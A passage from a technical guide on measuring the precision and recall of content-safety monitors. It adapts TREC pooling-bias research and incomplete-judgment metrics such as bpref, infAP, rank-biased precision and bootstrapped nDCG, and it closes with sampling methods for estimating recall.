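| TREC-8 cross-language | 6.3% | |
| TREC 2001 cross-language | 8.0% | |
| AQUAINT news, 2005 | 3.2% | 23% |
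| Terabyte web, 2004 | 9.6% | 45.5% |
| Terabyte web, 2005 | 3.9% | 17.7% |

(Zobel's figures for TREC-3 and TREC-5 come from leaving out one run at a time, which is the gentler version. The largest change for TREC-8 comes from Soboroff (2010), in *Test Collection Diagnosis and Treatment*.)

Switching assessors can also change scores by 1% or 2%, so researchers treated changes of that size as noise and considered those collections reusable. The cross-language collections needed more caution. In the 2001 collection, built for searching Arabic text, 9 of 28 runs lost more than 10% of their score. For 7 of the 25 topics, a single group had found more than half of the known relevant documents. The organizers suspected that the main causes were the small number of participating groups (ten) and the variety of their methods.

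A year later, with nine groups, only one run lost more than 5%. Systems had matured by then, but the track had also begun handing out shared tools such as translation dictionaries, which Soboroff notes may have made the groups' results more alike. If so, part of the improvement comes from the retrained-copy effect, and the 2002 collection may be less fair to an unusual new system than it appears.

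### AQUAINT and the crowded pool

AQUAINT, the collection of a million news articles described in the first section, looked sound when TREC built it in 2005. TREC reused 50 topics from an older collection, choosing ones on which search systems had done badly. Many of the contributing runs involved some human interaction, which had usually produced good pools.

The run that relied so heavily on documents only it had found came from Chris Buckley of Sabir Research. Most systems build queries from the words of the topic, but Buckley used the 250 terms that occurred most often in the documents already labeled relevant in the older collection, then tuned their weights to find those documents. The resulting queries scored 0.90 on the older collection but only 0.266 on AQUAINT, slightly above the median. Although runs with middling scores rarely find much that others miss, about 405 of the 2,750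 documents this run put into the pool were relevant ones that no other run contributed, the highest proportion for any run in the history of TREC's main collections. Leaving them out cut its score by 23%, to 0.202. The next most affected run lost 12% and the others 8% or less, so the average loss of 3.2% gave little sign of the problem.

Buckley and colleagues used a measure called titlestat to look for what the 405 documents had in common. Titlestat is roughly the chance that a document contains a given word from the topic's title. For the known relevant documents, it was 0.588 in the older collection and 0.719 in AQUAINT, and it was higher in AQUAINT for 48 of the 50 topics. For Buckley's 405 unique finds, it was 0.530. The topics were the same and both collections were mostly news, so the most likely explanation is that AQUAINT had plenty of relevant articles with few title words and the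 pool missed them.

Search systems sensibly rank documents containing the topic's title words first. AQUAINT had about twice as many documents as the older collection, so more of them contained those words. At rank 55, where the pool stopped, the runs were still returning many articles with title words, many of them relevant. Other kinds of relevant article ranked lower, so nobody read them. This happened even on topics with few known relevant documents.

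The terabyte collections, with 25 million web pages each, probably have a stronger form of the same bias. Their titlestat values are about 0.9, and most of their runs searched with only the title words. But the 2005 collection had an average change of 3.9%, only slightly more than AQUAINT's. Buckley and colleagues call their evidence of bias in these collections circumstantial, because no contributing run was different enough to expose it.

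For a monitor, the equivalent of a title word is an overt statement of harm, such as a user naming the crime they want help with. Most monitors will score those conversations highest. If reviewers read a fixed number of top-scoring conversations a week, overt cases can take up all of those reviews as traffic grows. Reviewers would then miss requests that a user has disguised as fiction or spread over several innocent-looking questions. A new monitor that is good at finding disguised requests would be like Buckley's run, except that nobody would have labeled the conversations it found.

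An evaluator can check for this by listing overt terms for the policy and comparing how often they appear in harmful cases from different sources. If 90% of the harmful cases from flags contain such a term, but only 60% of those from a random sample do, the flags are missing less overt harm. The difference between sources matters more than the level in any one source, since one small web collection had a titlestat of 0.850 and no other sign of missing labels.

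Buckley and colleagues checked that collection by building another run in the same unusual way and having an assessor read its first 15 unjudged documents for each topic. They found less than one new relevant document per topic. The assessor also rejudged five old documents per topic to make sure the new and old labels were comparable. A company could copy this by training a monitor only on harmful cases without overt terms, then labeling the unlabeled conversations it scores highest. Finding many new harmful cases would prove that the set has a gap, but finding few would be reassuring only about the kinds of harm such a monitor can find.

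### The test with labels from a language model

The experiment by Nelson and colleagues that the first section described was a leave-out test by family, run on 11 search systems with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The results varied a lot by dataset:

| Dataset | Pairs of systems in the wrong order | Largest loss of score (scale 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| TREC-COVID (pandemic research) | 10 | 0.055 |
| FiQA (financial questions) | 8 | 0.033 |
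| FinRAGBench-V (financial documents) | 1 | 0.012 |
| Natural Questions (general questions) | 0 | 0.008 |

They attribute the good result on Natural Questions to greater overlap between what the families found. The same systems can therefore be ranked fairly on one dataset and unfairly on another, so a company should run the test separately for each policy.

Judging the left-out family's documents removed every error. This is nearly true by definition, since an error here is a departure from the order of systems under the full labels, and judging those documents restores the full labels. The result does show that judging them fully corrects for missing labels, but it can't correct wrong ones. On TREC-COVID, even with every system's documents judged, the model's labels and the published human labels gave different orders for 12 of the 55 pairs of systems.

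The better argument for labeling a new monitor's flags before scoring it is the low cost. In a deployment at JPMorganChase, Nelson and colleagues started with 5 search configurations and grew to 62 over four weeks, judging only the new documents that each added configuration retrieved. The 766,350 judgments cost about $800, and at that price a company has little excuse for skipping this step.

Language models tend to mark more documents relevant than people do. In *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (2026), models that saw only the query marked 71% and 63% of documents relevant in two collections where people had marked 44% and 32%. With fuller written criteria, the models marked 60% and 51%. Earlier research found that collections with too many relevant documents tend to do badly on leave-out tests, so generous labeling may make a set less fair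 to new monitors as well as less accurate. An LLM judge should at least see the whole policy, not just its name.

### Reading the result

The largest change is more informative than the average, as AQUAINT shows, and an average over only two or three monitors means very little. Soboroff advises ignoring very weak systems, since a fall from 0.002 to 0.001 halves the score but has no practical importance. For the rest, the evaluator should compare the change with the difference they want to detect. If two monitors are 3 points apart and leaving one out moves its score by 10, the evaluator can't use the set to tell which is better.

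Stable ranks aren't enough if the recall figure itself matters. Voorhees and colleagues removed the 1,131 relevant documents in TREC-8 that only manual runs had found. New pools that included neural systems recovered fewer than 100 of them, so the set lost a fifth of its known positives. The ranking still barely changed (correlation 0.98), partly because the manual runs were so far ahead that they stayed on top without those documents.

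That correlation also averages over 50 topics. In the main TREC-8 experiment, new labels from assessors raised the number of known relevant documents for one topic from 28 to 32. On that topic alone, a neural run rose 53 places, although its score rose only from 0.002 to 0.019. A handful of missing labels could have a similar effect when a company measures recall for one rare policy.

Some comparisons are still valid on a set that fails the test. A and B both contributed to the set, and reviewers labeled everything they flagged, so their pooled recalls have the same ratio as their true recalls (the section on comparing two monitors explains this in more detail). If a new monitor scores higher than one that contributed, that result is also valid, because missing labels can only lower the new monitor's count of catches. If the new monitor scores lower, the comparison is inconclusive until reviewers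 have labeled the rest of its flags. Two new monitors may score differently only because one is more similar to the old monitors. These conclusions all assume that the existing labels are correct.

Before scoring a new monitor, an evaluator can quickly check what share of its flags already have labels. Carterette and colleagues call this share "reuse". They add that a search system that finds few of the known relevant documents is probably poor, while one that finds many and also returns many unjudged documents could be either good or mediocre. This rule is reasonable on average for search engines, but it could mislead evaluators about a monitor built to catch what the old ones missed, which might find few known cases and still be valuable.

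### When to stop using a set

Labeled sets go out of date as monitors change. *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026) filled in missing labels for 25 search systems and found that on average 17.1% of their top ten results were relevant but had never been labeled. The share was higher for recent and more advanced systems, the ones a developer most wants to measure. If each new monitor flags many unlabeled harmful cases, developers can no longer use the old labels to estimate its recall.

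TREC had to give up on the labeled set from its 2021 deep learning track soon after building it. The passage collection had grown nearly 16-fold that year, and the number of relevant passages grew with it. Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2025) report in *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track* that the judging budget ran out before assessors had found a reasonably complete set of relevant passages. NIST now discourages use of the collection because of pooling bias, according to *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (2025).

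In 2022 the organizers rejected any query for which at least 40% of the judged passages were relevant when the judging budget ran out. A share that high suggests that many more relevant passages had not been judged. Evaluators shouldn't apply the 40% threshold unchanged to monitors, especially on generated test sets, which are about half harmful by design. They can instead check the last batch that reviewers labeled. If reviewers were still finding harmful cases at a steady rate when they stopped, the set is far from complete.

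Developers can also make a labeled set unreliable by tuning on it. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* mentions a warning against using the deep learning collections for repeated experiments, since systems may become fitted to those judgments. A company that has adjusted its monitor's threshold or prompt against the same labels for a year should expect inflated scores, even if the labels were complete at first. It can keep the old harmful cases to check that an update still catches them, but it needs new labels to estimate recall.

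## Scoring a monitor when many items are unjudged

Labeling a new monitor's flags before scoring it usually takes little work, but sometimes it isn't possible. The company may have deleted the old conversations, or the evaluator may be using a published test set whose reviewers are no longer available. New reviewers may also apply the policy differently from the original ones, as Fröbe, Gienapp and colleagues warn in *Bootstrapped nDCG Estimation in the Presence of Unjudged Documents*. The evaluator then has to use the existing labels and decide how to handle the missing ones.

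### One ranking under different rules

Suppose a monitor scores every conversation, and these are the ten highest-scoring ones, in descending order. H means labeled harmful, N labeled harmless and U unjudged.

H U N H U U N H N U

The labeled set contains no other harmful cases. The result depends heavily on how the evaluator treats the four unjudged items:

| Treatment of unjudged items | Measure | Result |
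|---|---|---|
| Count them as harmless | Average precision | 0.625 |
| Drop them | Average precision | 0.756 |
| Drop them | bpref | 0.667 |
| Infer them from a random sample | Average precision | 0.729 |
| Allow for either label | Rank-biased precision (p = 0.8) | 0.344 to 0.786 |
| Allow for either label | Precision at 10 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Simulate their labels | nDCG | 0.819 |

Only the three average-precision figures estimate the same quantity. The other measures have their own scales, so their numbers aren't comparable with these.

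Average precision takes the precision at the rank of each known harmful item and averages the results, with zero for any known harmful item missing from the list. If every U counts as harmless, the precisions at ranks 1, 4 and 8 are 1/1, 2/4 and 3/8, which average 0.625. Counting unjudged items as harmless is right if nearly all of them are, as TREC assumes for its pools. The standard scoring program for search experiments, trec_eval, also does this by default.

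Dropping the unjudged items leaves H N H N H N, which search researchers call a condensed list. The precisions become 1/1, 2/3 and 3/5, and average precision rises to 0.756. This assumes that unjudged items are harmful about as often as the judged items near them in the ranking. Even if that is true, the result tends to be slightly too high, because each harmful item counts toward its own precision and makes up a larger share of a shorter list.

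Buckley and Voorhees designed bpref (for "binary preference") for collections with missing labels. It penalizes a ranking for each judged harmless item that sits above a harmful one. With R known harmful items, the formula is:

bpref = (1 ÷ R) × sum over harmful items of (1 − number of judged harmless items above it ÷ R)

Bpref counts only the R highest-ranked harmless items. Here R is 3, and the harmful items have zero, one and two harmless items above them, so bpref is (1 + 2/3 + 1/3) ÷ 3 = 0.667. Average precision on the condensed list uses the same formula but divides the number of harmless items above each harmful item by that item's rank in the list instead of by R. Bpref is valid if harmful and harmless items at any given rank are equally likely to have labels.

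If the labels are a random sample, the evaluator can estimate what a full set would have shown. Yilmaz and Aslam, in *Inferred AP*, describe average precision as a small experiment: pick a harmful item at random, pick a random rank no lower than its own, and note whether the item there is harmful. The average outcome is average precision. At rank k, one of the k possible picks is the harmful item itself, and the labels above it show how often the others are harmful:

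estimated precision at rank k = (1 + d × h ÷ (h + n)) ÷ k

d is the number of items above rank k that belong to the population the reviewers sampled from. Of those, h are labeled harmful and n are labeled harmless. A tiny constant added to h and n prevents division by zero. Inferred average precision, or infAP, is the average of these estimates over the known harmful items. If all ten items belong to the sampled population, the estimates are 1, 0.625 and 0.5625, and infAP is 0.729. If the four unjudged items are outside that population, the formula counts them as harmless and infAP is 0.625 again. So the evaluator needs to know which items the reviewers could have drawn, as well as which ones they labeled.

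Reviewers often label a larger share of some groups of items than of others. *Building Reliable Test and Training Collections in Information Retrieval* (Kanoulas, 2009) extends infAP to this case by dividing the items into groups called strata, each with its own random sample. The extended formula replaces d × h ÷ (h + n) with the sum of that expression over the strata. The final average also weights each stratum in proportion to its estimated number of harmful items, which is its size times the harmful share of its labels. Suppose reviewers labeled 90 of 100 high-scoring items and found 45 harmful, then labeled 300 of 1,000 others and found 15 harmful. Each stratum would have an estimated 50 harmful items, so the two would have equal weight.

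An evaluator who doesn't want to guess can report a range. Rank-biased precision, a measure by Alistair Moffat and Justin Zobel, works well for this. It models a reader who starts at the top and moves from each item to the next with probability p:

RBP = (1 − p) × sum over harmful items of p^(rank − 1)

With p = 0.8, the known harmful items contribute 0.344 to the score. The unjudged items would add 0.334 if all were harmful, and everything below rank 10 could add at most 0.8^10, or 0.107. Researchers call the width of the resulting range, 0.442, the residual. This range holds whatever the missing labels are, as long as the existing ones are correct. Precision at 10 likewise ranges from 3/10 if the four unjudged items are harmless to 7/10 if they are all harmful.

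Ranges are harder to calculate for measures that depend on the total number of harmful items, as Lu, Moffat and Culpepper explain in *The Effect of Pooling and Evaluation Depth on IR Metrics*. In the example, average precision is lowest, at 0.569, when the item at rank 10 is harmful and the other three unjudged items are harmless. It is higher, at 0.625, when all four are harmless, because the item at rank 10 no longer adds a low precision to the average. The highest value, 0.856, occurs when the items at ranks 2, 5 and 6 are harmful and the one at rank 10 isn't. Harmful items further down the ranking could lower the score further.

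The same problem affects normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), one of the most common measures in search research. With yes-or-no labels, a harmful item at rank i adds 1 ÷ log2(1 + i) to the total, and the evaluator divides that total by what it would be if the known harmful items were ranked first. In the example, nDCG is 1.746 ÷ 2.131 = 0.819 if the unjudged items are harmless.

Fröbe and colleagues use bootstrapping, a form of repeated resampling. They fill in the missing labels at random, usually 1,000 times, and study the distribution of the resulting nDCG scores. In their best version, the chance that an unjudged item is labeled harmful is the average of the harmful share among all judged items and the harmful share among judged items in the ranking being scored. They take the most frequent score as the estimate and a high percentile as an upper limit. This is reasonable if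 unjudged items resemble judged ones.

The procedure never increases the number of known harmful items, so that scores stay comparable between systems. It can label an unjudged item harmful only by moving the label from a known harmful item that the ranking missed. The example has no such item, so every simulated score is 0.819. If the labeled set had two more harmful items that the ranking missed, the scores would range from 0.592 to 0.937. A monitor that caught every known harmful case and many new ones, which is what a developer would want, would get no credit for the new ones.

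### Experiments with random deletion

Much of the evidence for these methods comes from experiments in which researchers deleted labels at random from a well-labeled collection. Buckley and Voorhees did this with TREC-8, the TREC-10 collection of 1.7 million web pages, and the TREC-12 collection, which has the same documents as TREC-8 but 100 topics. For each topic they kept the same percentage of the relevant and irrelevant labels, lowering that percentage in 16 steps from 90% to 1%. At each step they ranked between 73 and 124 runs using the remaining labels and compared the ranking with the original. They treated rankings with a correlation above 0.9 as practically the same.

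The rank correlation for bpref stayed above 0.9 until only 50% of the labels were left on TREC-10, the noisiest of the three, and until 25% were left on TREC-8. Average precision held up less well. As labels were removed, average precision scores fell steadily, while bpref scores rose slowly. The experiments used bpref-10, a variant that replaces R with R + 10 inside the sum so that topics with one or two relevant documents don't give erratic scores. The results for the smallest label sets mean little because, with 1% of the labels, between 78% and 92% of topics had just one relevant document left.

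The deletion was random, so every system lost labels at about the same rate. But when the pool is built from the flags of monitors A and B, only monitor C has unlabeled flags. Buckley and Voorhees write that they assume the labels are "fair, though incomplete", and they had doubts about novel systems. A good system that finds documents for new reasons might also return more irrelevant documents that nobody has judged, and bpref would not count these against it. Some evidence was reassuring, since only 70 of the 124 TREC-8 runs had contributed to the pool and bpref agreed well with average precision across all 124. But that average precision counted unjudged documents as irrelevant, so the agreement doesn't show whether either measure was fair to new systems. They concluded that the question needed more work.

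Yilmaz and Aslam tested infAP in much the same way on TREC-8. The errors below are typical differences from average precision computed with all the labels, and the correlations are between rankings of systems.

| Labels kept | infAP error | bpref error | infAP correlation | bpref correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.027 | 0.148 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 5% | 0.046 | 0.197 | 0.84 | 0.81 |

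The errors make bpref look worse than it is, because it was not designed to estimate average precision. When the goal is to rank systems, infAP has only a small advantage over bpref. Its main benefit is that it estimates a quantity with a known meaning, so an evaluator can also say how uncertain the estimate is. Kanoulas derives confidence intervals by adding the uncertainty from having only some of the relevant documents to the uncertainty in the precision at each one. With 10% to 30% of the labels on three TREC collections, the great majority of the 95% intervals contained the true value.

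The stratified version makes better use of labels that reviewers concentrated near the top. In 2006, a TREC track on web search had full labels for the top 50 documents of each run, plus a random sample from further down. Its organizers computed infAP from the random sample alone because the original formula couldn't combine the two sets of labels. Kanoulas recreated this design on TREC-8 with 3.5% of the labels, half from the top document of each run and half random. The typical error was 0.021 for systems that had contributed to the pool and 0.015 for those that hadn't.

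This doesn't show that the method is fair to every system added later. The true scores in the test also counted everything outside the original pool as irrelevant, so the test couldn't detect errors caused by relevant documents the pool had missed. A later system's top documents may never have had a chance of selection, and Fröbe and colleagues point out that inference doesn't really work in that case.

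### When the gaps fall on newcomers

Tetsuya Sakai's earlier work popularized condensed lists, which are made by dropping unjudged documents from a ranking. He found that scoring these lists with ordinary measures worked better than bpref, but he had deleted labels at random. In *On the Robustness of Information Retrieval Metrics to Biased Relevance Assessments*, Sakai (2009) repeated the comparison with more realistic gaps, building pools from fewer systems or from fewer documents per system. When the labels favored particular systems or the top of the pool, condensed lists were no longer necessarily better than counting unjudged documents as irrelevant. Condensed average precision still generally beat bpref and rank-biased precision.

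Fröbe and colleagues measured the errors by leaving out one research group at a time, as in the leave-out test. They used the news collection Robust04 and two collections of around a billion web pages each, ClueWeb09 and ClueWeb12. The upper part of the table gives typical errors in the left-out group's nDCG, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Robust04 | ClueWeb09 | ClueWeb12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error, unjudged counted as irrelevant | 0.058 | 0.076 | 0.113 |
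| Error, condensed list | 0.068 | 0.087 | 0.092 |
| Error, unjudged counted as relevant | 0.210 | 0.338 | 0.307 |
| Error, bootstrapped | 0.056 | 0.074 | 0.083 |
| Share of judged documents that were relevant | 20% | 26% | 36% |
| Share of unjudged documents that were relevant | 4% | 20% | 33% |

(In the third row, the number of relevant labels in the pool limited how many unjudged documents could count as relevant.)

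The last two rows explain much of the pattern. Documents that only one group found were less often relevant than the rest of the pool. A condensed list ignores this difference, so it tends to overestimate the new system. It did worse than counting unjudged documents as irrelevant on Robust04, where the difference was large, and better on ClueWeb12, where the difference was small. Bootstrapping had the lowest error on all three collections, but on Robust04 and ClueWeb09 it only slightly beat the better of the two simple rules. On ClueWeb09 it also ranked systems less accurately than counting unjudged documents as irrelevant did, with a correlation of 0.72 against 0.82.

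They also tried the methods on TREC-COVID, using the extra labels that *BEIR* had collected for documents the original pool missed. The last column gives the nDCG of three neural models, computed with those labels.

| Model | Unjudged in top ten | Counted as irrelevant | Condensed list | Bootstrapped | With extra labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANCE | 22% | 0.652 | 0.772 | 0.747 | 0.735 |
| ColBERT | 17% | 0.680 | 0.770 | 0.741 | 0.734 |
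| TAS-B | 41% | 0.481 | 0.705 | 0.633 | 0.555 |

The best run from the first round of TREC-COVID scored 0.679, and all its top documents had labels. With the extra labels, ANCE and ColBERT beat that run, but TAS-B did not. Counting unjudged documents as irrelevant would have put ANCE below the run, and using the condensed list would have put TAS-B above it. Only the bootstrapped scores agreed with all three results.

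However, three models is a small sample, and bootstrapping can fail in the same way as a condensed list. On the topics where between a quarter and half of TAS-B's top documents were unjudged, none of the unjudged documents turned out to help its score. Counting them as irrelevant gave the correct figure of 0.597, while the condensed list gave 0.875 and bootstrapping gave 0.847. Both methods overestimated the score because they extrapolated from TAS-B's judged documents, which included good ones, to its unjudged documents.

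Reporting a range avoids such mistakes but often doesn't show which system is better. On ClueWeb12, the plain range from Fröbe and colleagues recovered only 55% of the correct orderings between a new system and the others on individual topics, although 99.8% of the orderings it gave were correct. Using the 95th percentile of the simulated scores as the upper limit raised recovery to 67% and lowered accuracy to 99.0%, a loss small enough to accept for many purposes.

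Switching to rank-biased precision without reporting its range doesn't solve the problem. Lu and colleagues ran the leave-out test by research group. On the 2009 ClueWeb topics, where the pool went only 12 documents deep, the left-out group lost on average 49% of its average precision and 41% of its rank-biased precision. On TREC-8 the losses were 4% and 3%. They advise treating any score with great care when only a minority of a new system's top results have labels.

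### Shrinking the collection

Recent work changes the collection instead of the scoring rule. Running neural search models on a billion pages takes a lot of computation, so researchers sometimes test them on a small part of a collection. *Corpus Subsampling*, by Fröbe, Parry and colleagues, compares ways to choose that part. One existing method keeps relevant documents and adds random ones up to a target size. With a target of 1,000 documents, it inflated nDCG by 0.31 to 0.53 on three of four collections, because random pages are easy to tell from relevant ones. Keeping only the judged documents inflated scores much less, by at most 0.031.

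Their own method keeps the top 100 documents from every contributing run, including documents that nobody judged. This cut ClueWeb09 from a billion pages to about 77,000 and gave nDCG scores statistically indistinguishable from those on the full collection. It also reproduces the full collection's errors, where the original labels underestimated left-out systems by up to 0.072 on average. A new system can no longer show that it finds relevant documents that every earlier run ranked below 100, because the smaller collection doesn't contain them.

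The subsampling experiments also show when condensed lists help. On the full ClueWeb12 collection, the researchers compared systems that had all lost their own group's unique labels. Counting unjudged documents as irrelevant gave a correlation of 0.30 with the true ranking, while condensed lists gave 0.70. On ClueWeb09 the two rules were nearly equal, at 0.57 and 0.59. When the researchers compared one left-out group with groups that had kept all their labels, condensed lists did worse on ClueWeb09 (0.83 against 0.93) and better on ClueWeb12 (0.94 against 0.90). Condensing tends to inflate the scores of systems with gaps in their labels, which matters less if all the systems have similar gaps.

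A company could use the same idea to test a monitor that is too expensive to run on all traffic. It could keep every conversation that any older monitor scored fairly high, using a cutoff well below the threshold for labeling, and run the new monitor on those. This would measure how well the new monitor separates harmful conversations from suspicious-looking harmless ones, but not what it catches among conversations that all the older monitors scored low. Random harmless conversations are the right ones for estimating the false positive rate.

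### Monitors that only flag

Average precision, bpref, rank-biased precision and nDCG need a ranking, which a yes-or-no monitor doesn't give. Even when a monitor gives scores, people act only on the conversations that pass the threshold. Clarke, Culpepper and Moffat (2015) faced this problem in *Assessing Efficiency-Effectiveness Tradeoffs in Multi-Stage Retrieval Systems Without Using Relevance Judgments*, which studies the fast filters that search engines use to pick candidates for a slower ranking stage. A filter's output is an unordered set, so Clarke et al. reject measures that reward good ordering near the top.

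They add that a filter with low recall doesn't necessarily harm the final search results, because a user may need only a few of many relevant documents. But when a cheap monitor selects conversations for a more expensive one to check, the whole system misses every harmful conversation that the cheap monitor drops.

Ranking measures are still somewhat useful for monitors that output scores. For instance, rank-biased precision suits a review queue that people read from the top and may stop reading at any point. To assess the monitor's flags, the evaluator needs precision, recall and the false positive rate.

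Monitor C from the first section shows how the rules work when many items are unjudged. The pool contains every conversation that A or B flagged. Suppose A and B both falsely flagged the same 250 conversations, so the pool has 3,400 labeled conversations, 750 of them harmful. C flagged 900 of the labeled conversations, 450 of them harmful, and another 1,100 that have no labels.

| Measure for C | Unjudged counted as harmless | Unjudged dropped | Range | True value |
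|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 22.5% | 50% | 22.5% to 77.5% | 32.5% |
| False positive rate | 0.16% | 17% | 0.05% to 0.16% | 0.14% |
| Recall | 60% | 60% | 0.05% to 84% | 65% |

Dropping the unjudged flags overestimates precision for the same reason that condensed lists overestimate newcomers. Half of C's labeled flags are harmful, but only 200 of its 1,100 unlabeled ones are. Dropping unjudged conversations also badly distorts the false positive rate, because the only harmless conversations with labels are ones that A or B wrongly flagged. If we assume that nearly all conversations are harmless, the range for this rate is narrow enough to be useful.

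Both simple rules give C its pooled recall of 60%, because both use only the known harmful cases. The range for recall comes from these limits:

lowest recall = known catches ÷ (known catches + known misses + unjudged unflagged items)

highest recall = (known catches + unjudged flags) ÷ (known catches + unjudged flags + known misses)

C has 300 known misses, and 995,500 conversations have neither a flag from C nor a label. If all of those were harmful, recall would be 450 ÷ 996,250, or 0.05%. That is absurd, but recall remains uncertain even if harm is assumed to be rare. If only one in a thousand of them were harmful, C would have about 1,000 more misses, and recall would be between 26% and 54%, depending on C's unlabeled flags. The false positive rate would hardly change.

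Measures that remain reliable when labels are missing still can't account for harmful conversations that nobody labeled. Adding unjudged documents to a collection can't change its bpref score, which Buckley and Voorhees count as a strength. This helps when comparing search systems. But if a monitor misses another 5,000 unlabeled harmful conversations, its recall should fall, and bpref would not change. Condensed average precision has the same limitation because it also averages over only the known harmful items.

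For everything except recall, which needs labels from unflagged conversations, the best rule depends mainly on where the labels came from:

- If reviewers drew a random sample from a population that includes the new monitor's flags, the evaluator should infer the missing labels from the sample and give a confidence interval. When some items had a better chance of selection than others, the calculation has to allow for this, as the stratified version of infAP does.
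- If the labels came from other monitors' flags, the evaluator should report precision as a range, together with the share of flags that have labels. A newcomer whose lowest possible precision is above an old monitor's precision is more precise, and one whose highest possible precision is below it is less precise. Anything in between is undecided.
- If the range is too wide to be useful, conversations that only one old monitor flagged are a better guide to the newcomer's unlabeled flags than the pool as a whole. In the example, 18% of the conversations that only A flagged were harmful, as were 11% of those that only B flagged. Applying these rates to C's 1,100 unlabeled flags gives a precision of 28% to 32%. The numbers are invented, so the near match with the true 32.5% proves nothing, but the method at least avoids the optimism of a condensed list.
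- If two newcomers have similar shares of unjudged flags, the evaluator can compare them on their labeled flags alone. The result is a hint about which is more precise and shouldn't be read as an estimate of either one's precision.

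## Estimating recall by sampling what the monitor did not flag

No scoring rule can make up for having no labels on unflagged items, so somebody has to read some of them. *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) did this for a search system and found recall far below what its users believed.

IBM's STAIRS system held just under 40,000 documents (about 350,000 pages) for the defense in a large corporate lawsuit. The two main defense attorneys wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals searched on each request until the attorney who wrote it confirmed in writing that the results were good enough. The attorneys had said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents, and they thought they were getting that many. Across the 40 requests that Blair and Maron scored, precision averaged 79% and recall 20%, and only one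 search reached 75% recall.

The 20% figure is an upper limit on average recall because it leaves out relevant documents missed in the parts of the database that Blair and Maron did not sample. For most requests, fewer than 2% of the documents in the database were relevant, so a random sample of manageable size would have contained too few relevant ones. Blair and Maron therefore chose parts of the unretrieved material that they expected to be rich in relevant documents and sampled at random within those parts. The attorneys judged the samples without knowing that these weren't search results. Blair and Maron then scaled up the number of relevant documents found to estimate how many the searches had missed in those parts. They say that they may not have found even half of the missing documents. If they found exactly half, average recall was about 11%.

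The attorneys could not notice the problem from the results they saw, most of which were relevant. Many of the missing documents used different words. For instance, people involved in an accident tended to call it an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". A company whose reviewers see mostly correct flags can be misled in the same way.

### The basic estimate

If the evaluator can sample from everything the monitor left unflagged, the result is an estimate of recall instead of a ceiling. The steps are:

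1. Label the flagged items, or a random sample of them, and multiply the number of flags by the precision to get the number of catches.
2. Label a random sample of the unflagged items. The harmful share of this sample estimates the elusion rate, which is the share of all unflagged items that are harmful.
3. Multiply the elusion rate by the number of unflagged items to get the number of misses.
4. Divide the catches by the catches plus the misses.

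Monitor A from the first section flags 2,000 conversations, 600 of them harmful, and leaves 998,000 unflagged, 400 of them harmful. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged conversations would contain about four harmful ones. If it contains exactly four, the estimated elusion rate (the share of unflagged conversations that are harmful) is 0.04%, which gives an estimated 399 misses and recall of 600 / 999, or 60%.

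A monitor that flagged nothing would have an elusion rate of only 0.1% in this population, so a rate of 0.04% is informative only alongside the number of harmful cases the monitor caught. The evaluator also has to scale up the harmful cases found in the unflagged sample before adding them to those the monitor caught. Without scaling, recall would appear to be 99%, because the monitor flagged 600 of the 604 known harmful cases.

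The sample contained only four misses, and another sample could easily have contained two or seven. The exact 95% interval for a count of four runs from 1.09 to 10.24. Each miss in the sample represents 99.8 conversations, so the interval for A's total misses is 109 to 1,022, and the interval for its recall is 37% to 85%. Even with more than 10,000 labels, the evaluator can't tell whether A catches most of the harm.

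The estimate also tends to be slightly too high. It rises more when a sample contains too few misses than it falls when a sample contains too many. For A, the average estimate over many samples of 10,000 would be about 62%. The bias can be serious with smaller samples. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) gives an example in which 100 labels each from the retrieved and unretrieved documents produced an average estimate of 31% when true recall was 25%. The paper also points out that developers who evaluate their own system and report only the estimate have an incentive to use a small sample, since it is less likely to contain a miss.

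### Intervals for recall, and what zero finds mean

The textbook 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It works poorly for recall because the possible estimates are skewed when the sample contains few misses. If the sample contains none, the formula gives a recall of 100% plus or minus zero. In a 2009 TREC exercise on legal search, the same kind of formula gave one team an upper limit of 107% for recall, although the team was known to have missed several relevant documents.

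Webber tested nine interval methods by simulation. In a scenario modeled on legal search, where between 0.3% and 11.5% of documents were relevant, the textbook 95% interval contained the true recall only 86% of the time. Harm is often rarer than that, so the textbook method would probably do worse for many monitors. A cruder method, which treats all the harmful cases in the labels as one random sample, produced intervals that contained the true recall only 70% of the time. For monitor A, it would give an interval of 56% to 64% based on 604 harmful cases. That is far too narrow, because 600 of those cases are catches and only four provide any information about misses.

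The method Webber recommends was right 95% of the time in all three of his scenarios. It simulates many possible values for the number of harmful items in the flagged and unflagged groups, each consistent with the labels. When the sample is a small part of a group, this is close to drawing the group's harmful share from a beta distribution:

harmful share ~ Beta(0.5 + harmful labels, 0.5 + harmless labels)

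The full version (a beta-binomial distribution) also accounts for the items that reviewers have already seen. The evaluator draws a value for each group, calculates recall, and repeats this 40,000 times. The interval is the middle 95% of the results. For monitor A it is about 39% to 82%, slightly narrower than the exact interval, which tends to be wider than necessary.

If a random sample of n unflagged items contains no harmful ones, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that at most 3/n of the unflagged items are harmful. This is called the rule of three. It holds because, if a share p of the unflagged items is harmful, the chance that the sample includes none of them is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is 3.

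For example, suppose the evaluator wants to show that a monitor with 600 catches and 998,000 unflagged conversations has at least 90% recall. At that recall, the monitor would have missed at most about 67 harmful conversations, so the evaluator would need to label about 45,000 unflagged conversations and find no harmful ones. A monitor with exactly 90% recall would pass this test only 5% of the time, because a sample of that size would contain three misses on average. To pass reliably, a monitor needs recall well above 90%.

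### How many labels are enough

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing Content Moderation "Accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, worked out what such estimates would cost platforms. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation without defining it, and Wei and colleagues argue that this should mean precision and recall. They set the goal of estimating the harmful share of visible content to within 20% of its true value, with 95% probability. For a random sample, their formula comes to:

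labels needed = 96 × (1 − p) ÷ p

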